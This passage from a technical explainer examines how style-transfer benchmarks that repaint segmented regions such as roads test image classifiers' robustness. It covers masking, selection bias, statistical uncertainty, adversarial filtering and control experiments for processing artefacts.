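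A pre-trained network can also do poorly on a style image unlike anything in its training data. The style loss on a new painting rose with its distance from the most similar training painting, and this distance accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the loss. The network reproduced the styles of unseen paintings as well as those of familiar ones only after it had trained on about 16,000 paintings.

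This matters for the robustness tests because photographs of snow or gravel are not paintings. Ghiasi and colleagues tested the version trained on paintings with pictures of textures. Its median style loss was slightly lower than the texture-trained version's (18,320 against 19,780), but its mean was much higher (75,940 against 56,420), so most textures transferred well and a few transferred very badly. A tester should check some output from every style image before applying it to thousands of photographs, because low accuracy under a badly transferred style is little evidence of how the classifier handles the concept the style is named after.

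The network can process a whole dataset with little computation because it needs no training for a new style, and a style's 2,758 numbers are the same for every photograph. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers it as a ready-made module, with a listed time of a few milliseconds per picture on a graphics card. Even at AdaIN's slower 0.018 seconds per picture, applying all 42 style images to the ImageNet validation set would take about ten and a half hours and produce 2.1 million pictures.

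Using the same style image on every photograph also makes the results easier to compare. If the road under each racing car were restyled with a different picture of snow, some of the differences in results between cars would come from the style images. The tester should also keep the style image at a fixed size. TensorFlow recommends 256 by 256 pixels and notes that other sizes give different results, probably because the size changes how coarse the grain is in the network's input.

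### Putting the new road back into the photograph

The last step combines the restyled picture with the original. If $m$ is the mask, $x$ the photograph, $s$ the style image and $T(x,s)$ the output of the style-transfer network, the altered image is

$$x'=m\,T(x,s)+(1-m)\,x$$

The sam2aug pipeline mixes images the same way, but with a blurred mask. With a plain mask, $m$ is 1 on the road and 0 elsewhere, so only the road changes.

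The formula works whether the network restyles the whole photograph or only the road, but the resulting pictures differ. In the instructions that Santurkar and colleagues released with their code, the user downloads the masks and style images, then runs a script with only the name of a style file. The module they used accepts a content image and a style image but no mask, and its output has the same dimensions as the content image. Their pipeline therefore very probably restyles the whole photograph and then uses the mask to select the road.

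Restyling the whole photograph before applying a mask saves a lot of computing. The pipeline can use one restyled copy to make the road, the grass or the wheels snowy, because only the mask differs. Restyling each region separately would mean running the network again for every concept in the picture.

The drawback is that the surroundings affect how the repainted road looks, because the network calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ over the whole image, including the car, the trees and the sky. An invented example with the AdaIN formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the road fills half of a photograph and its activations in one channel have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The other half has a mean of 6 and the same standard deviation. The whole photograph then has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. The snow picture has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation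 of 3, as before.

| | Mean on the road | Standard deviation on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Whole image restyled, then masked | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Only the road restyled | 5.0 | 3.0 |

After the network restyles the whole image, the image has the snow's mean of 5. But the road started well below the image's average and stays below it, moving only from 2.0 to 2.3. The other half of the image, now at 7.7, brings the mean up to 5, and the mask then removes that half. In this channel, the road is hardly any snowier than before. Other channels may overshoot instead, and a real network has many layers, so the net effect is hard to predict.

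The same style image can therefore change one photograph strongly and another weakly, depending on what surrounds the road. A large region is less affected because it supplies most of the statistics itself. A test that compares grass with wheels may therefore compare changes of different strength as well as different concepts, because grass often fills half a picture and wheels rarely do.

Style also leaks across the border more directly. Each filter covers a small neighbourhood, but the area that affects a single output pixel grows with each layer. The layer sizes that Ghiasi and colleagues list imply that this area is roughly 100 pixels across, nearly half the width of the 224-pixel ImageNet pictures in the 2021 pipeline, although the nearest pixels normally count most. The restyled road next to a red car may therefore pick up a reddish tint unrelated to snow.

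With a plain mask, the altered image switches abruptly from restyled to original pixels at the border. A blurred mask like sam2aug's would soften this edge. If a mask stops two pixels short of a tyre, a dark rim of asphalt remains between the tyre and the snow.

Testers can avoid part of the leakage by applying AdaIN separately to each region of a photograph, using statistics calculated within that region. Huang and Belongie did this, and their decoder handled the result well even though it had only trained on pictures that each had a single style. In the example, the road would then have a mean of 5, though filters near the border would still mix the two sides.

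Masks also help preserve the outlines of objects, which can disappear when a whole image is restyled. In *Trapped in texture bias?*, Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) built a similar pipeline to test 68 models that segment or detect objects. They restyled photographs from COCO with AdaIN, using randomly chosen paintings, and found that a strong style sometimes erased the outlines. They then used masks drawn by people to restrict the new style to either the objects or the background. This restored the outlines because only one side of each border had changed.

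A restored outline can make a classifier test too easy. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that the boundary of the stylized area shows a human viewer exactly where the object is. Repainting everything around a racing car similarly traces the car's silhouette. A classifier that uses shape could classify the altered picture more easily than a natural one with the same background, and the accuracy drop would then understate how much the classifier depends on the road.

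A mask cannot remove faults inside the repainted region. Theodoridis and colleagues observed that the encoder and decoder leave slight artefacts there even when the style strength is zero.

### The fourteen styles

Santurkar and colleagues chose 14 styles by hand, with three style images for each. They fall roughly into four groups:

| Kind of change | Styles |
|---|---|
| Ground and water | snow, sand, gravel, dirt, water |
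| Materials | wooden, metallic, furry |
| Patterns | floral, graffiti, mosaics, TV static |
| Colour schemes | black and white, fall colours |

Using three images helps show whether a result depends on one particular picture. If a classifier fails on racing cars with the first snow image but not with the other two, the cause is probably something specific to that image, such as a blue tint, and it would be wrong to report that the classifier can't handle snow. However, three images don't cover the range of fresh, trodden, wet and dirty snow that a driver might meet.

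Santurkar and colleagues describe the transformations as realistic, but some of them are not. Snow, gravel and dirt occur on real roads, and graffiti occasionally does, but fur and TV static do not. The unrealistic styles can still show whether a classifier is sensitive to the look of the road, but failing on them has little direct bearing on how the classifier would perform in use.

Style transfer is unnecessary for "black and white", because a program can remove colour exactly by replacing each pixel with a grey of the same brightness. Style transfer also changes the texture to match the style image, so a drop in accuracy may not come from the missing colour. Huang and Belongie describe a useful control that changes the texture but mostly keeps the photograph's colours. They adjust the colours of the style image to match the photograph before transferring the style. Comparing a white, grainy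 road with a grey, grainy one would show whether the classifier reacts to the colour of snow or to its texture.

### Snow as a surface

Style transfer can make the road white, change its contrast and give it a fine grain. Real snow changes a street in many other ways, most of which the method cannot reproduce because of its mathematics.

Tyre tracks on a snowy street, for example, run along the road and end at a car's wheels. To draw them, the model would need the position of the wheels and the direction the car came from. The Gram matrix and the channel statistics contain no positions from the style image, so the model has no information about where tracks belong. If the style image contains tracks, streaks may appear anywhere on the road.

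The repainted surface also lacks depth. Deep snow buries kerbs and lane markings and rises around the tyres, but style transfer is designed to preserve the photograph's layout, so a painted line on the asphalt is likely to remain visible as a line in the snow, and the wheels still stand on a flat surface. Nor does the grain get finer with distance, as stones do in a photograph of a gravel road, because the network applies the same scale and shift to a channel at every position.

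The lighting also stays the same. A shadow on the original road remains as a darker patch, perhaps in the wrong shade for snow. Real snow would reflect light onto the underside and doors of a car and settle on its bonnet and roof, but the car lies outside the mask, so its pixels don't change.

Similar limits apply to the other styles. A real wooden wheel has wooden spokes and a rim, whereas the "wooden" wheel in these tests is a rubber tyre and a metal hub with the colour and grain of wood. Polished metal and water get much of their appearance from reflections, which the method does not model. Gatys and colleagues met a similar limit when they transferred the look of a photograph of New York at night to one of London by day, and the output was not fully photorealistic. Newer pipelines use text-guided diffusion models, which can redraw objects and shapes as well as surfaces.

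In these test sets, "snow" means a snow-like surface within the outline of the road. The car and the light stay the same, which helps isolate the effect of the road. But the altered pictures leave out most of what winter changes, so they are less suited to predicting how the classifier will do in winter. They could be easier than real winter photographs, because the car is clean and fully visible, or harder, because dry, sunlit cars on white ground are rare in the classifier's training data.

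## Turning altered images into a benchmark

Repainting the road in one photograph shows only how a classifier handles that photograph. To learn whether the classifier depends on roads more generally, a tester has to repeat the change across many photographs and summarise the results. Santurkar and colleagues used such results both to diagnose classifiers and to test their repair method. For the repair tests, they kept only concepts that caused large drops in accuracy, because a repair needs errors to correct. The results of those tests therefore don't show how much altering a typical concept lowers accuracy.

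### The procedure

The tester needs labelled test photographs, a trained classifier, a list of concepts and a list of styles. The procedure is then:

1. Run the segmentation models on every photograph and store the masks.
2. For each class and concept, collect the photographs of that class in which the concept's mask covers at least 100 pixels.
3. For each style, repaint the concept in all of these photographs.
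4. Run the classifier on the original and altered versions.
5. Record the accuracy drop for this combination of concept, style and class.

The output is a table with an entry for each combination of class, concept and style. For ImageNet, the two segmentation models have 1,412 concepts between them, so with 14 styles and 1,000 classes the table has almost 20 million possible entries. Most are empty because, for example, few photographs of a fish contain a stove.

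Santurkar and colleagues ran the procedure on four classifiers that they had trained from scratch. They trained a VGG16 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and another VGG16 and the smaller ResNet-18 on Places-365. All the photographs came from the standard test sets, so none of the classifiers had trained on them. Each style takes under eight hours on one graphics card, so running all 14 styles on one classifier takes less than five days. Their released code also accepts custom style files, so testers can add new kinds of changes.

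The drops in the table can be averaged over classes or over photographs, and the results can differ. Suppose a classifier loses five correct answers on 50 photographs of one class and four on ten photographs of another. The drops are 10 and 40 percentage points. The average drop is 25 points if both classes count equally and 15 if every photograph does. A report should state which average it uses, since the first describes a typical class and the second a typical photograph in the collection.

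There are also two ways to count failures. The accuracy drop counts the right answers that become wrong after the change, minus the wrong answers that become right, as a share of all the photographs. For the repair benchmark, Santurkar and colleagues used a failure rate, which is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. In the invented example of 40 racing cars, the classifier lost ten of its 32 correct answers, which is an accuracy drop of 25 percentage points and a failure rate of 31 percent. If the snow had also turned two wrong answers into right ones, the accuracy drop would have shrunk to 20 points while the failure rate stayed at 31 percent. The failure rate suits a test of repairs because it leaves out errors that the classifier already made without the snow.

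### Which concepts enter the repair benchmark

Santurkar and colleagues used an automatic filter to choose concepts for the repair benchmark. A concept had to meet three conditions:

- It affects at least three classes.
- It appears in at least 20 percent of the test images of each of these classes.
- Changing it causes a drop of at least 15 percent on the images that contain it.

The invented figures below show how the filter might treat the concept "road" if the 15 percent means percentage points of accuracy. Each class has 50 test photographs.

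| Class | Photographs with road | Correct answers lost | Drop (points) | Meets the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 40 | 10 | 25 | Yes |
| School bus | 35 | 7 | 20 | Yes |
| Fire engine | 30 | 5 | 17 | Yes |
| Traffic light | 12 | 1 | 8 | No, the drop is too small |
| Ox | 6 | 2 | 33 | No, road is too rare |

A single photograph can determine whether the benchmark includes a concept. Road is included because three classes qualify, one of which is fire engine. If the classifier had stopped recognizing four fire engines instead of five, the drop for that class would have been 13 points, too small to qualify, and road would have been excluded.

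Santurkar and colleagues set these conditions to test repairs. They wanted to know whether a repair made with one class also helps others, so each concept needed several classes. The minimum frequency and drop ensure that each class has some errors to correct.

For the VGG16 classifier on ImageNet, the published results by concept cover only 17 of the 182 concepts from the DeepLab model and six of the 1,230 from the LVIS model. Eleven of the 17 are surfaces or scenery, such as grass, sky, sea and concrete wall. The six from LVIS are baby, jacket, plate, shirt, trousers and wheel. The 20 percent condition probably removes most of the other concepts, since few of the 1,230 LVIS objects appear in a fifth of the photographs of any class, let alone three classes. The benchmark therefore mainly tests common backgrounds and clothing. It would not test whether a classifier depends heavily on a rarer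 object, such as a particular tool next to one kind of machine.

Santurkar and colleagues also reduced the 14 styles to eight: black and white, fall colours, floral, graffiti, furry, wooden, gravel and snow. They kept two from each of four groups (ground, materials, patterns and colour schemes), so the range of changes stays broad. But accuracy drops more for some styles than for others, so an average over eight styles isn't comparable with an average over 14. Some of their diagnostic charts of ImageNet results cover all 14 styles for VGG16 but only eight for ResNet-50. A fair comparison of the two classifiers should use only the eight styles they share.

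### Concepts that define the class

Some concepts pass the automatic filter but make no sense as tests. If a classifier's accuracy drops on poodles with a gravel texture, the drop doesn't show that it relies on irrelevant features, because it should use the dog's appearance to classify the image.

Such cases would also make the repair test meaningless. If a repair trains the classifier on a terrier, the classifier may learn to label any restyled dog a terrier, so we have no reason to expect better accuracy on poodles.

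Santurkar and colleagues therefore checked the flagged combinations of concept and class by hand and removed those in which the concept overlapped heavily with the object that defines the class. They removed "dog" and "bird" for particular breeds and species, and "person" for items of clothing such as a suit. They removed only these combinations, so "person" could stay in the benchmark for classes such as tench, a kind of fish, because a person holding the fish is not part of it.

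This exclusion applies to the repair benchmark, but the diagnostic charts still include some concepts that are essential to the class. The chart for racing cars lists "car" next to "road" and "grass", and the one for stoves lists "stove" and "oven". A drop after restyling the road suggests that the classifier uses context, whereas a classifier that recognises cars would be expected to do worse when the car itself is restyled. Readers have to separate the two kinds of concept themselves.

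Careful testers could disagree about whether to exclude some combinations. For example, a wheel is part of a unicycle, but a person might still recognise a unicycle with a wooden-looking wheel. A program could measure how much the concept's mask overlaps with the box that annotators drew around the object, but overlap is only a rough guide, because a cellist may fill much of the box around a cello without being part of the cello. Two people could decide independently which combinations to exclude, and reporting the results with and without the disputed cases would show how much these decisions matter.

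### What ten photographs can show

ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a concept that appears in 20 percent of them appears in ten photographs. Each photograph then counts for 10 percentage points, so the smallest drop that reaches the 15 percent threshold for one style image is 20 points, or two photographs.

The classifier gives the same output every time, so its results on those ten photographs are certain. But if it lost two correct answers out of ten, we still don't know how many it would lose on a thousand other photographs of the same kind.

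A Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true rates compatible with an observed count. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) put these intervals around the accuracies of 204 ImageNet classifiers. The table shows 95 percent intervals for a classifier that loses one in five correct answers. It assumes that the photographs are a random sample and that no wrong answers become right.

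| Photographs | Correct answers lost | Measured drop (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 3 to 56 |
| 30 | 6 | 20 | 8 to 39 |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 10 to 34 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 18 to 23 |

With ten photographs, the true drop could be anywhere from negligible to more than half. Even if all 50 photographs of a class contain the concept, the interval runs from 10 to 34 percent. A ranking of concepts within one class is therefore unreliable unless the differences are large.

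Two lost answers are also weak evidence that the change does any harm. If restyling a table changed predictions at random, and was as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one, two changed answers would both be losses one time in four.

Matched pairs reduce the uncertainty somewhat. If $b$ answers go from right to wrong, $c$ go from wrong to right, and there are $n$ photographs, the standard error of the drop is approximately

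$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For the 40 racing cars, $b$ is 10 and $c$ is 0, so the standard error is 6.8 percentage points and the 95 percent interval around the 25-point drop runs from about 12 to 38. If the snowy pictures had shown 40 different cars, with the same two accuracies, the interval would have been about 5 to 45. Pairing narrows the interval because an unusually difficult car appears in both sets of pictures. The formula is too rough for sets of ten, where the exact interval is safer.

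### Many styles, few photographs

Using more styles doesn't make up for having few photographs, because the altered versions of one photograph can all fail for the same reason. Eight styles with three images each turn ten photographs into 240 altered pictures. But if one photograph shows a small, dark school bus partly behind a tree, the classifier may fail on all 24 versions of it, whatever the road looks like.

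The standard formula for clustered samples shows how much this matters. With $n$ photographs, $k$ versions of each, and a correlation $\rho$ between the results for two versions of the same photograph, the effective number of independent pictures is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If we assume a correlation of 0.5, the 240 pictures count as about 19 independent ones. Adding more styles barely raises this effective number, which can never exceed $n/\rho$ (here 20), where $n$ is the number of photographs and $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, the effective number falls to about 12. More photographs are needed to test whether a result holds for the class, although adding styles does help show whether it depends on one particular texture.

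Santurkar and colleagues report bootstrapped 95 percent intervals for drops averaged over styles. A bootstrap draws a new sample at random from the existing results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average, many times over, to measure how much it varies. The interval depends on what the bootstrap draws. If it draws styles and always keeps the same ten photographs, the interval shows how much the drop varies between styles, and it can be narrow even if the ten photographs are unusual. If it treats all 240 pictures as independent, the interval will also be too narrow. To describe the uncertainty about the class, the bootstrap should draw photographs, each with all of its altered versions.

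### Choosing the largest drops

Small samples become a bigger problem when a benchmark keeps only the combinations with large drops. Some combinations pass this filter because the classifier depends on the concept, and others because the few available photographs happened to be difficult.

Suppose that restyling a certain concept costs the classifier 5 percent of its answers in every class, perhaps only because of editing artefacts, and never corrects an answer. In a class with ten photographs, the chance of losing at least two is

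$$1-0.95^{10}-10\times0.05\times0.95^{9}\approx0.086$$

About one class in twelve would pass the 15 percent threshold by luck. The average measured drop in these classes would be about 21 points, four times the true effect.

Requiring three affected classes gives some protection, but less for common concepts, because they have more chances to pass. If every class has ten photographs and the results for different classes are independent, the chance that at least three pass by luck is:

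| Classes in which the concept is common | Chance that at least three pass (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 48 |

Real benchmarks will differ from this calculation because many classes have more than ten photographs with the concept, and averaging over styles removes some of the noise. But the three-class condition protects least for the most common concepts, such as grass and people.

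In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues studied the same kind of bias in the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues collected. They compare the problem to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. These coins look rigged from their records, and only new flips can show that they are fair.

Recht and colleagues chose photographs for the new test set partly by the share of crowd workers who agreed that each one showed its label. They measured an average share of 73 percent for the new images and 71 percent for the old ones. Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image and found 80.7 percent for the new images and 85.2 percent for the old ones. The new images had seemed slightly easier partly because the selection favoured images whose measured share was high by chance. Correcting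 for this left only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

Running the classifier again on the same pictures gives identical outputs, so it doesn't provide a second measurement. A tester can instead choose the concepts with one set of photographs and measure the drops on another. Splitting ten photographs leaves only five for each purpose, so a reliable check needs a larger collection. Santurkar and colleagues tested repairs on style images they had held back, but new textures do not remove the bias that comes from choosing concepts and measuring drops on the same photographs.

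Selection also means the benchmark can't show how common such failures are. The 23 concepts in the VGG16 results might be 23 of 30 that are common enough to test, or 23 of several hundred. The benchmark would look the same in both cases, although the classifier would be much more fragile in the first. To estimate how common the failures are, a tester needs the procedure's complete table, including the concepts that made no difference.

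Requiring a minimum drop in accuracy also excludes classes that the classifier already handles badly. If the classifier labels only one of ten photographs correctly before the change, accuracy can fall by at most 10 points, so the class cannot pass the filter. This probably matters more for Places-365, where the classifiers are right only 54 percent of the time.

### Comparing classifiers

Even without a filter, a smaller drop doesn't always mean a better classifier. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent on a harder test, and another that falls from 90 to 76 percent. The second model loses more but is still slightly more accurate. They recommend comparing each model with what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

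$$\text{effective robustness}=\text{acc}_2-\beta(\text{acc}_1)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the ordinary accuracy, $\text{acc}_2$ is the accuracy on the harder test, and $\beta$ is the trend across standard models, which Taori and colleagues estimated from 78 of them. Two classifiers per dataset are too few to estimate a trend, but the pairs that Santurkar and colleagues used have similar accuracies overall, so the correction would probably be small.

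A filter based on one classifier's errors causes a more serious problem, as ImageNet-A shows. The dataset consists of downloaded, labelled photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on these photographs. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Test sets made without such a filter showed no similar jump. The jump occurs at that level because ResNet-50 was the filter, so it does not mark the point where classifiers become robust.

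The selected failures can also fool other networks, however. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-A, reports that a new ResNet-50 trained from scratch classified only 2.17 percent of the photographs correctly, and that the photographs also fooled other models. A suite built from VGG16's failures may therefore contain many images that are hard for ResNet-50 as well, but it would still be unfair to conclude from it that VGG16 is the weaker model.

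Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this unfairness on four language datasets. They used each of 18 models in turn to remove the easy questions, then tested all the models on what remained. The ranking depended on which model did the filtering. Models usually fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model they were built on, and none rose. In one dataset, most models normally scored between 80 and 90 percent, but none scored above 45 percent after the strongest filter. The scores were then so close together that a few questions could change the order. The size of the effect may be different for images, but the cause is the same.

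Filtering can also remove things that a benchmark should keep testing. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that filtering can eliminate tests of skills that the filtering model already has. If VGG16 handles restyled sky well, a suite built from its failures will leave sky out, and a newer classifier that depends on sky will score too high. Using failures that several models share, as the later ImageNet-D suite does, makes the selection less dependent on one model but still leaves out concepts that all the models handle well. To compare classifiers, it is better to choose concepts by how often they appear and test every classifier on the same pictures.

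Filtering for items that models get wrong also selects bad test items. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left more questions on which human annotators disagreed about the answer. In an altered-image suite, the equivalent items would be photographs in which the mask spilled onto the object or the new texture made the class unrecognisable. These are likely to cause errors in any classifier, so selecting for large drops will make them more common in the benchmark than in the full set of altered images.

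## Checking that the altered images are valid tests

If snow spills over the bonnet of a racing car and the classifier mislabels the picture, the benchmark counts an error even though the picture no longer tests what the tester intended. Before trusting a score, the tester needs to check that the labels are still right, that only the look of the road has changed, and that the pictures are plausible enough for a failure to matter. A picture of a racing car on a road of TV static passes the first check, because the car is still clearly a racing car, but fails the third, because no real road looks like that.

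Santurkar and colleagues report only two checks, both manual. They inspected masks to set the thresholds, and they excluded concepts that define the class. Neither check measures what share of the altered images is faulty.

### Is the label still right?

The most direct check is to show people the altered pictures and ask what is in them. They should not see the original first, because someone who already knows that a picture shows a school bus will find the bus more easily. Open questions are impractical for ImageNet, since few people can tell 120 breeds of dog apart. A yes-or-no question such as "Is there a school bus in this picture?" is easier, and ImageNet's annotators answered questions of this kind. Some pictures should contain no bus, because otherwise a person could be right by always answering yes.

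People also make mistakes on ordinary photographs, so the tester needs their answers on the originals too. Suppose people recognise the object in 97 percent of the originals and 90 percent of the altered versions. The change has made the task harder for people, and a classifier whose accuracy falls by 7 points has lost no more accuracy than they did.

Even with millions of pictures, people only need to check a random sample. If they find no unrecognisable pictures among 300, the true share is probably below 1 percent. However, faulty pictures are more common among the classifier's failures than in a random sample. In the invented example of 40 racing cars, two unrecognisable pictures are only 5 percent of the set, but if the classifier failed on both, they are a fifth of its ten new errors. The tester should therefore have people look at the failures in a separate check, mixed with pictures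 the classifier got right so that they can't guess which ones it failed on.

The original label is less likely to stay correct for scenes, because the surface often helps define the class. Places-365 has a category for snowfields as well as several for other fields. If the pipeline turns a grassy field white and the classifier outputs "snowfield", the test counts an error, but many people would give the same answer. Asking them whether the picture shows a field would not reveal the problem, since a snowfield is also a field. A better check is to have them choose between the original label and the classifier's new answer without telling them which is which.

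Human labels can't show whether anything else changed. People may recognise a car from its outline even if the processing has damaged its surface, and they may not notice a faint halo that affects a classifier.

### Measuring what changed

A program can check an altered image by comparing it with the original pixel by pixel. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes such a check for tests of vision-language models. An image editor makes one change, such as replacing seagulls with pigeons, and a segmentation model marks where the change belongs. The program then compares the colour, local contrast and structure of the two versions. The altered image passes only if enough has changed inside the marked area and little has changed outside it.

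The 2021 pipeline automatically meets the second requirement because it copies every pixel outside the mask from the original. Checking the first requirement is more useful for this pipeline, since restyling a whole photograph and then masking it can leave some roads almost unchanged. Correctly classifying such an image is no evidence that the classifier can handle snow.

To measure structure, researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches at the same position in two images. For patches $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

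$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+k_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+k_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+k_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+k_2)}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. The score falls if the brightness or contrast differs, or if light and dark areas no longer line up.

A similarity score averaged over the whole picture can obscure a small fault. A halo two pixels wide along an outline of 400 pixels covers less than 2 percent of a 224 by 224 picture, so it barely affects the average, but it lies along the edge a classifier would use to identify the car's shape. A low score doesn't prove that something went wrong, because snow is supposed to change the road. Similarity measures show how much changed but can't separate intended changes from unintended ones. To do that, the tester needs a control edit, which puts the picture through the same processing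 without making the intended change.

### Style transfer with the style turned off

Theodoridis and colleagues used such a control in their test of 68 models on restyled COCO photographs. These models segment and detect objects rather than classify images, so their scores don't apply directly to classifiers. But the experiment measured the harm style transfer does apart from the new style, which is also a concern in classifier tests.

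One test set contains three versions of COCO's validation photographs, with style transfer applied to the whole picture, only the objects or only the background. Restyling the whole picture can erase the outlines of objects, but the other two versions preserve them.

An outline is visible because the object differs from its surroundings in colour or texture. AdaIN rescales each feature channel to match the standard deviation of the style image, so a painting with little variation in a channel shrinks this difference. Suppose a cow and the grass behind it each fill half of a photograph, with activations of 6 and 2 in one channel, which gives a standard deviation of 2. If the painting's standard deviation is only 0.5, the difference between cow and grass falls from 4 to 1, and the painting's brush strokes can hide what remains.

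Masks don't remove the traces that the encoder and decoder leave even at zero style strength. The formula for mixing the old and new activations shows where these traces come from:

$$T(c,s,\alpha)=g\big((1-\alpha)f(c)+\alpha\,\text{AdaIN}(f(c),f(s))\big)$$

Here $c$ is the photograph, $s$ the style image, $f$ the encoder, $g$ the decoder and $\alpha$ the strength of the style, from 0 to 1. At a strength of 0, the formula reduces to $g(f(c))$, so the style image has no influence, but the photograph still passes through the encoder and decoder. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that this gives the same result as using the photograph as its own style image. The encoder shrinks the picture to a grid one eighth as wide and high, which discards fine detail and exact positions. The decoder fills these in from patterns it learned in training, so it doesn't restore the photograph exactly.

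They made a second series of pictures as a control by mixing pixels instead of activations:

$$P(c,t_\alpha,\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,c+\alpha\,t_\alpha$$

where $t_\alpha$ is the output of the first formula at strength $\alpha$. At a strength of 0, this gives the untouched photograph. At a strength of 1, both series give the same fully restyled picture. If a model does badly on weakly styled pictures from the first series but well on those from the second, the encoder and decoder are the likely cause. The comparison isn't exact in between, because the second series also contains less of the style. At a strength of 0.5, it mixes equal parts of the original and a half-strength restyling, which is roughly a quarter of the full effect.

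The two series use strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 20 different copies of each version. The copies of all three versions, plus the original photographs, make 61 datasets, so testing 68 models took 4,148 evaluations.

### What the processing did to the pictures

Theodoridis and colleagues measured the changes in shape and colour separately. For shape, they calculated the SSIM between gradient images, which record how sharply the brightness changes at each point and therefore emphasise edges. For colour, they used the Wasserstein distance between colour histograms, which is the average distance that the colour values would have to move to turn one histogram into the other. For a single colour channel with cumulative histograms $F$ and $G$, it is

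$$W=\sum_{v=0}^{255}|F(v)-G(v)|$$

If every pixel has a red value of 100 in one picture and 150 in the other, the distance is 50. The distance does not depend on where the colours are, so moving a patch of red from one corner to another would not change it.

For small objects, the shape score was almost the same at every strength in the first series, so nearly all the damage to their edges was already present at strength 0. COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels. Such an object covers at most about 16 cells of the encoder's coarse grid, which probably leaves the decoder too little information to rebuild the edges. The colour distance grew with style strength until about 0.3, then levelled off.

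The experiment scored the models by average precision, which is higher when a model finds more of the objects and lower when it makes more false detections. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the score on the original photographs.

| Restyled area | Objects counted | Zero style (%) | Full style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | All | 58 | 18 |
| Whole picture | Small | 19 | 4 |
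| Whole picture | Large | 78 | 28 |
| Objects only | All | 72 | 47 |
| Objects only | Large | 87 | 56 |
| Background only | Small | 63 | 63 |
| Background only | Large | 96 | 101 |

When the whole picture was restyled, the average score fell by 82 percent, and about half of that loss came from the processing alone, before any new style was added. A tester who compared only the originals with the fully restyled pictures would have attributed the whole loss to unfamiliar textures. The processing caused almost all of the loss for small objects, while the style caused most of it for large ones.

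The background results for small objects are harder to interpret. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the models use the surroundings to find small objects. But the score was as low at zero style as at full style, so unfamiliar textures don't explain the loss. The models may depend on context that the processing has degraded, or they may be reacting to damaged pixels next to the object.

Scores at full style were much higher when only the objects were restyled. Theodoridis and colleagues attribute this to the preserved outlines. Another possible reason is that the style covered a smaller part of the picture. They tested this by repeating the comparison with random black and white pixels instead of a painting's style, and the results did not support it. The models gained little from the clear silhouettes in the background-only pictures, although the score for large objects rose slightly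 above normal.

### Which models resisted the changes

A model's design mattered more than its training. When Theodoridis and colleagues compared designs with similar backbones, YOLACT++, SOTR and SOLOv2 kept the largest share of their normal scores. YOLACT++ was the most robust overall, while SOTR and SOLOv2 did best on medium and large objects. DETR kept the smallest share, but segmentation was not its main purpose. BMask and BCNet, which have special components for outlines and overlapping objects, surprisingly did no better than the popular Mask R-CNN.

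Deeper backbones of the same design generally helped, and Swin Transformers were more robust than ResNets of similar complexity. For small objects, these rankings were less clear and often reversed. Deformable convolutions, which adapt a filter's sampling locations to each image, helped consistently. Pre-training, longer training and data augmentation made little difference.

The designs ranked in a similar order at zero style, where only the processing alters the image, and at full style, which also adds new textures. A ranking on restyled pictures may therefore partly reflect how much processing artefacts affect each model.

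The style-transfer network in the 2021 pipeline also compresses and rebuilds each photograph, so it very probably leaves traces too, but the COCO scores can't show how much they lower a classifier's accuracy. A tester could find out by using each photograph as its own style image, applying the usual mask and running the classifier on the result. The module that Santurkar and colleagues used accepts any picture as the style image, so this control needs no new software.

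### Pasting onto a matching background

Cutting out an object and pasting it onto another background also leaves traces. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) separated the effect of these traces on image classifiers from the effect of the new background.

ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 450 test pictures each. A segmentation program called GrabCut cuts out the object, which is then pasted onto a background from another picture of the same class (Mixed-Same) or of a random class (Mixed-Rand).

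They made backgrounds by covering the original object with repeated strips of its surroundings. They avoided inpainting models, because such a model might have learned that flowers often have insects on them and so might paint one into the gap. They also checked the test pictures by hand and removed those with very bad cut-outs or much of the old background still attached.

The pictures in both sets have rough edges, traces of the old background and a patched new one. The main difference is whether the background suits the class. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured the dependence on backgrounds as

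$$\text{BG-gap}=\text{acc}(\text{Mixed-Same})-\text{acc}(\text{Mixed-Rand})$$

The table's last two columns split the total loss of accuracy into the part that appears with a same-class background and the BG-gap. One ResNet-50 classifier was trained on all of ImageNet, and the other only on ImageNet pictures from the nine broad classes.

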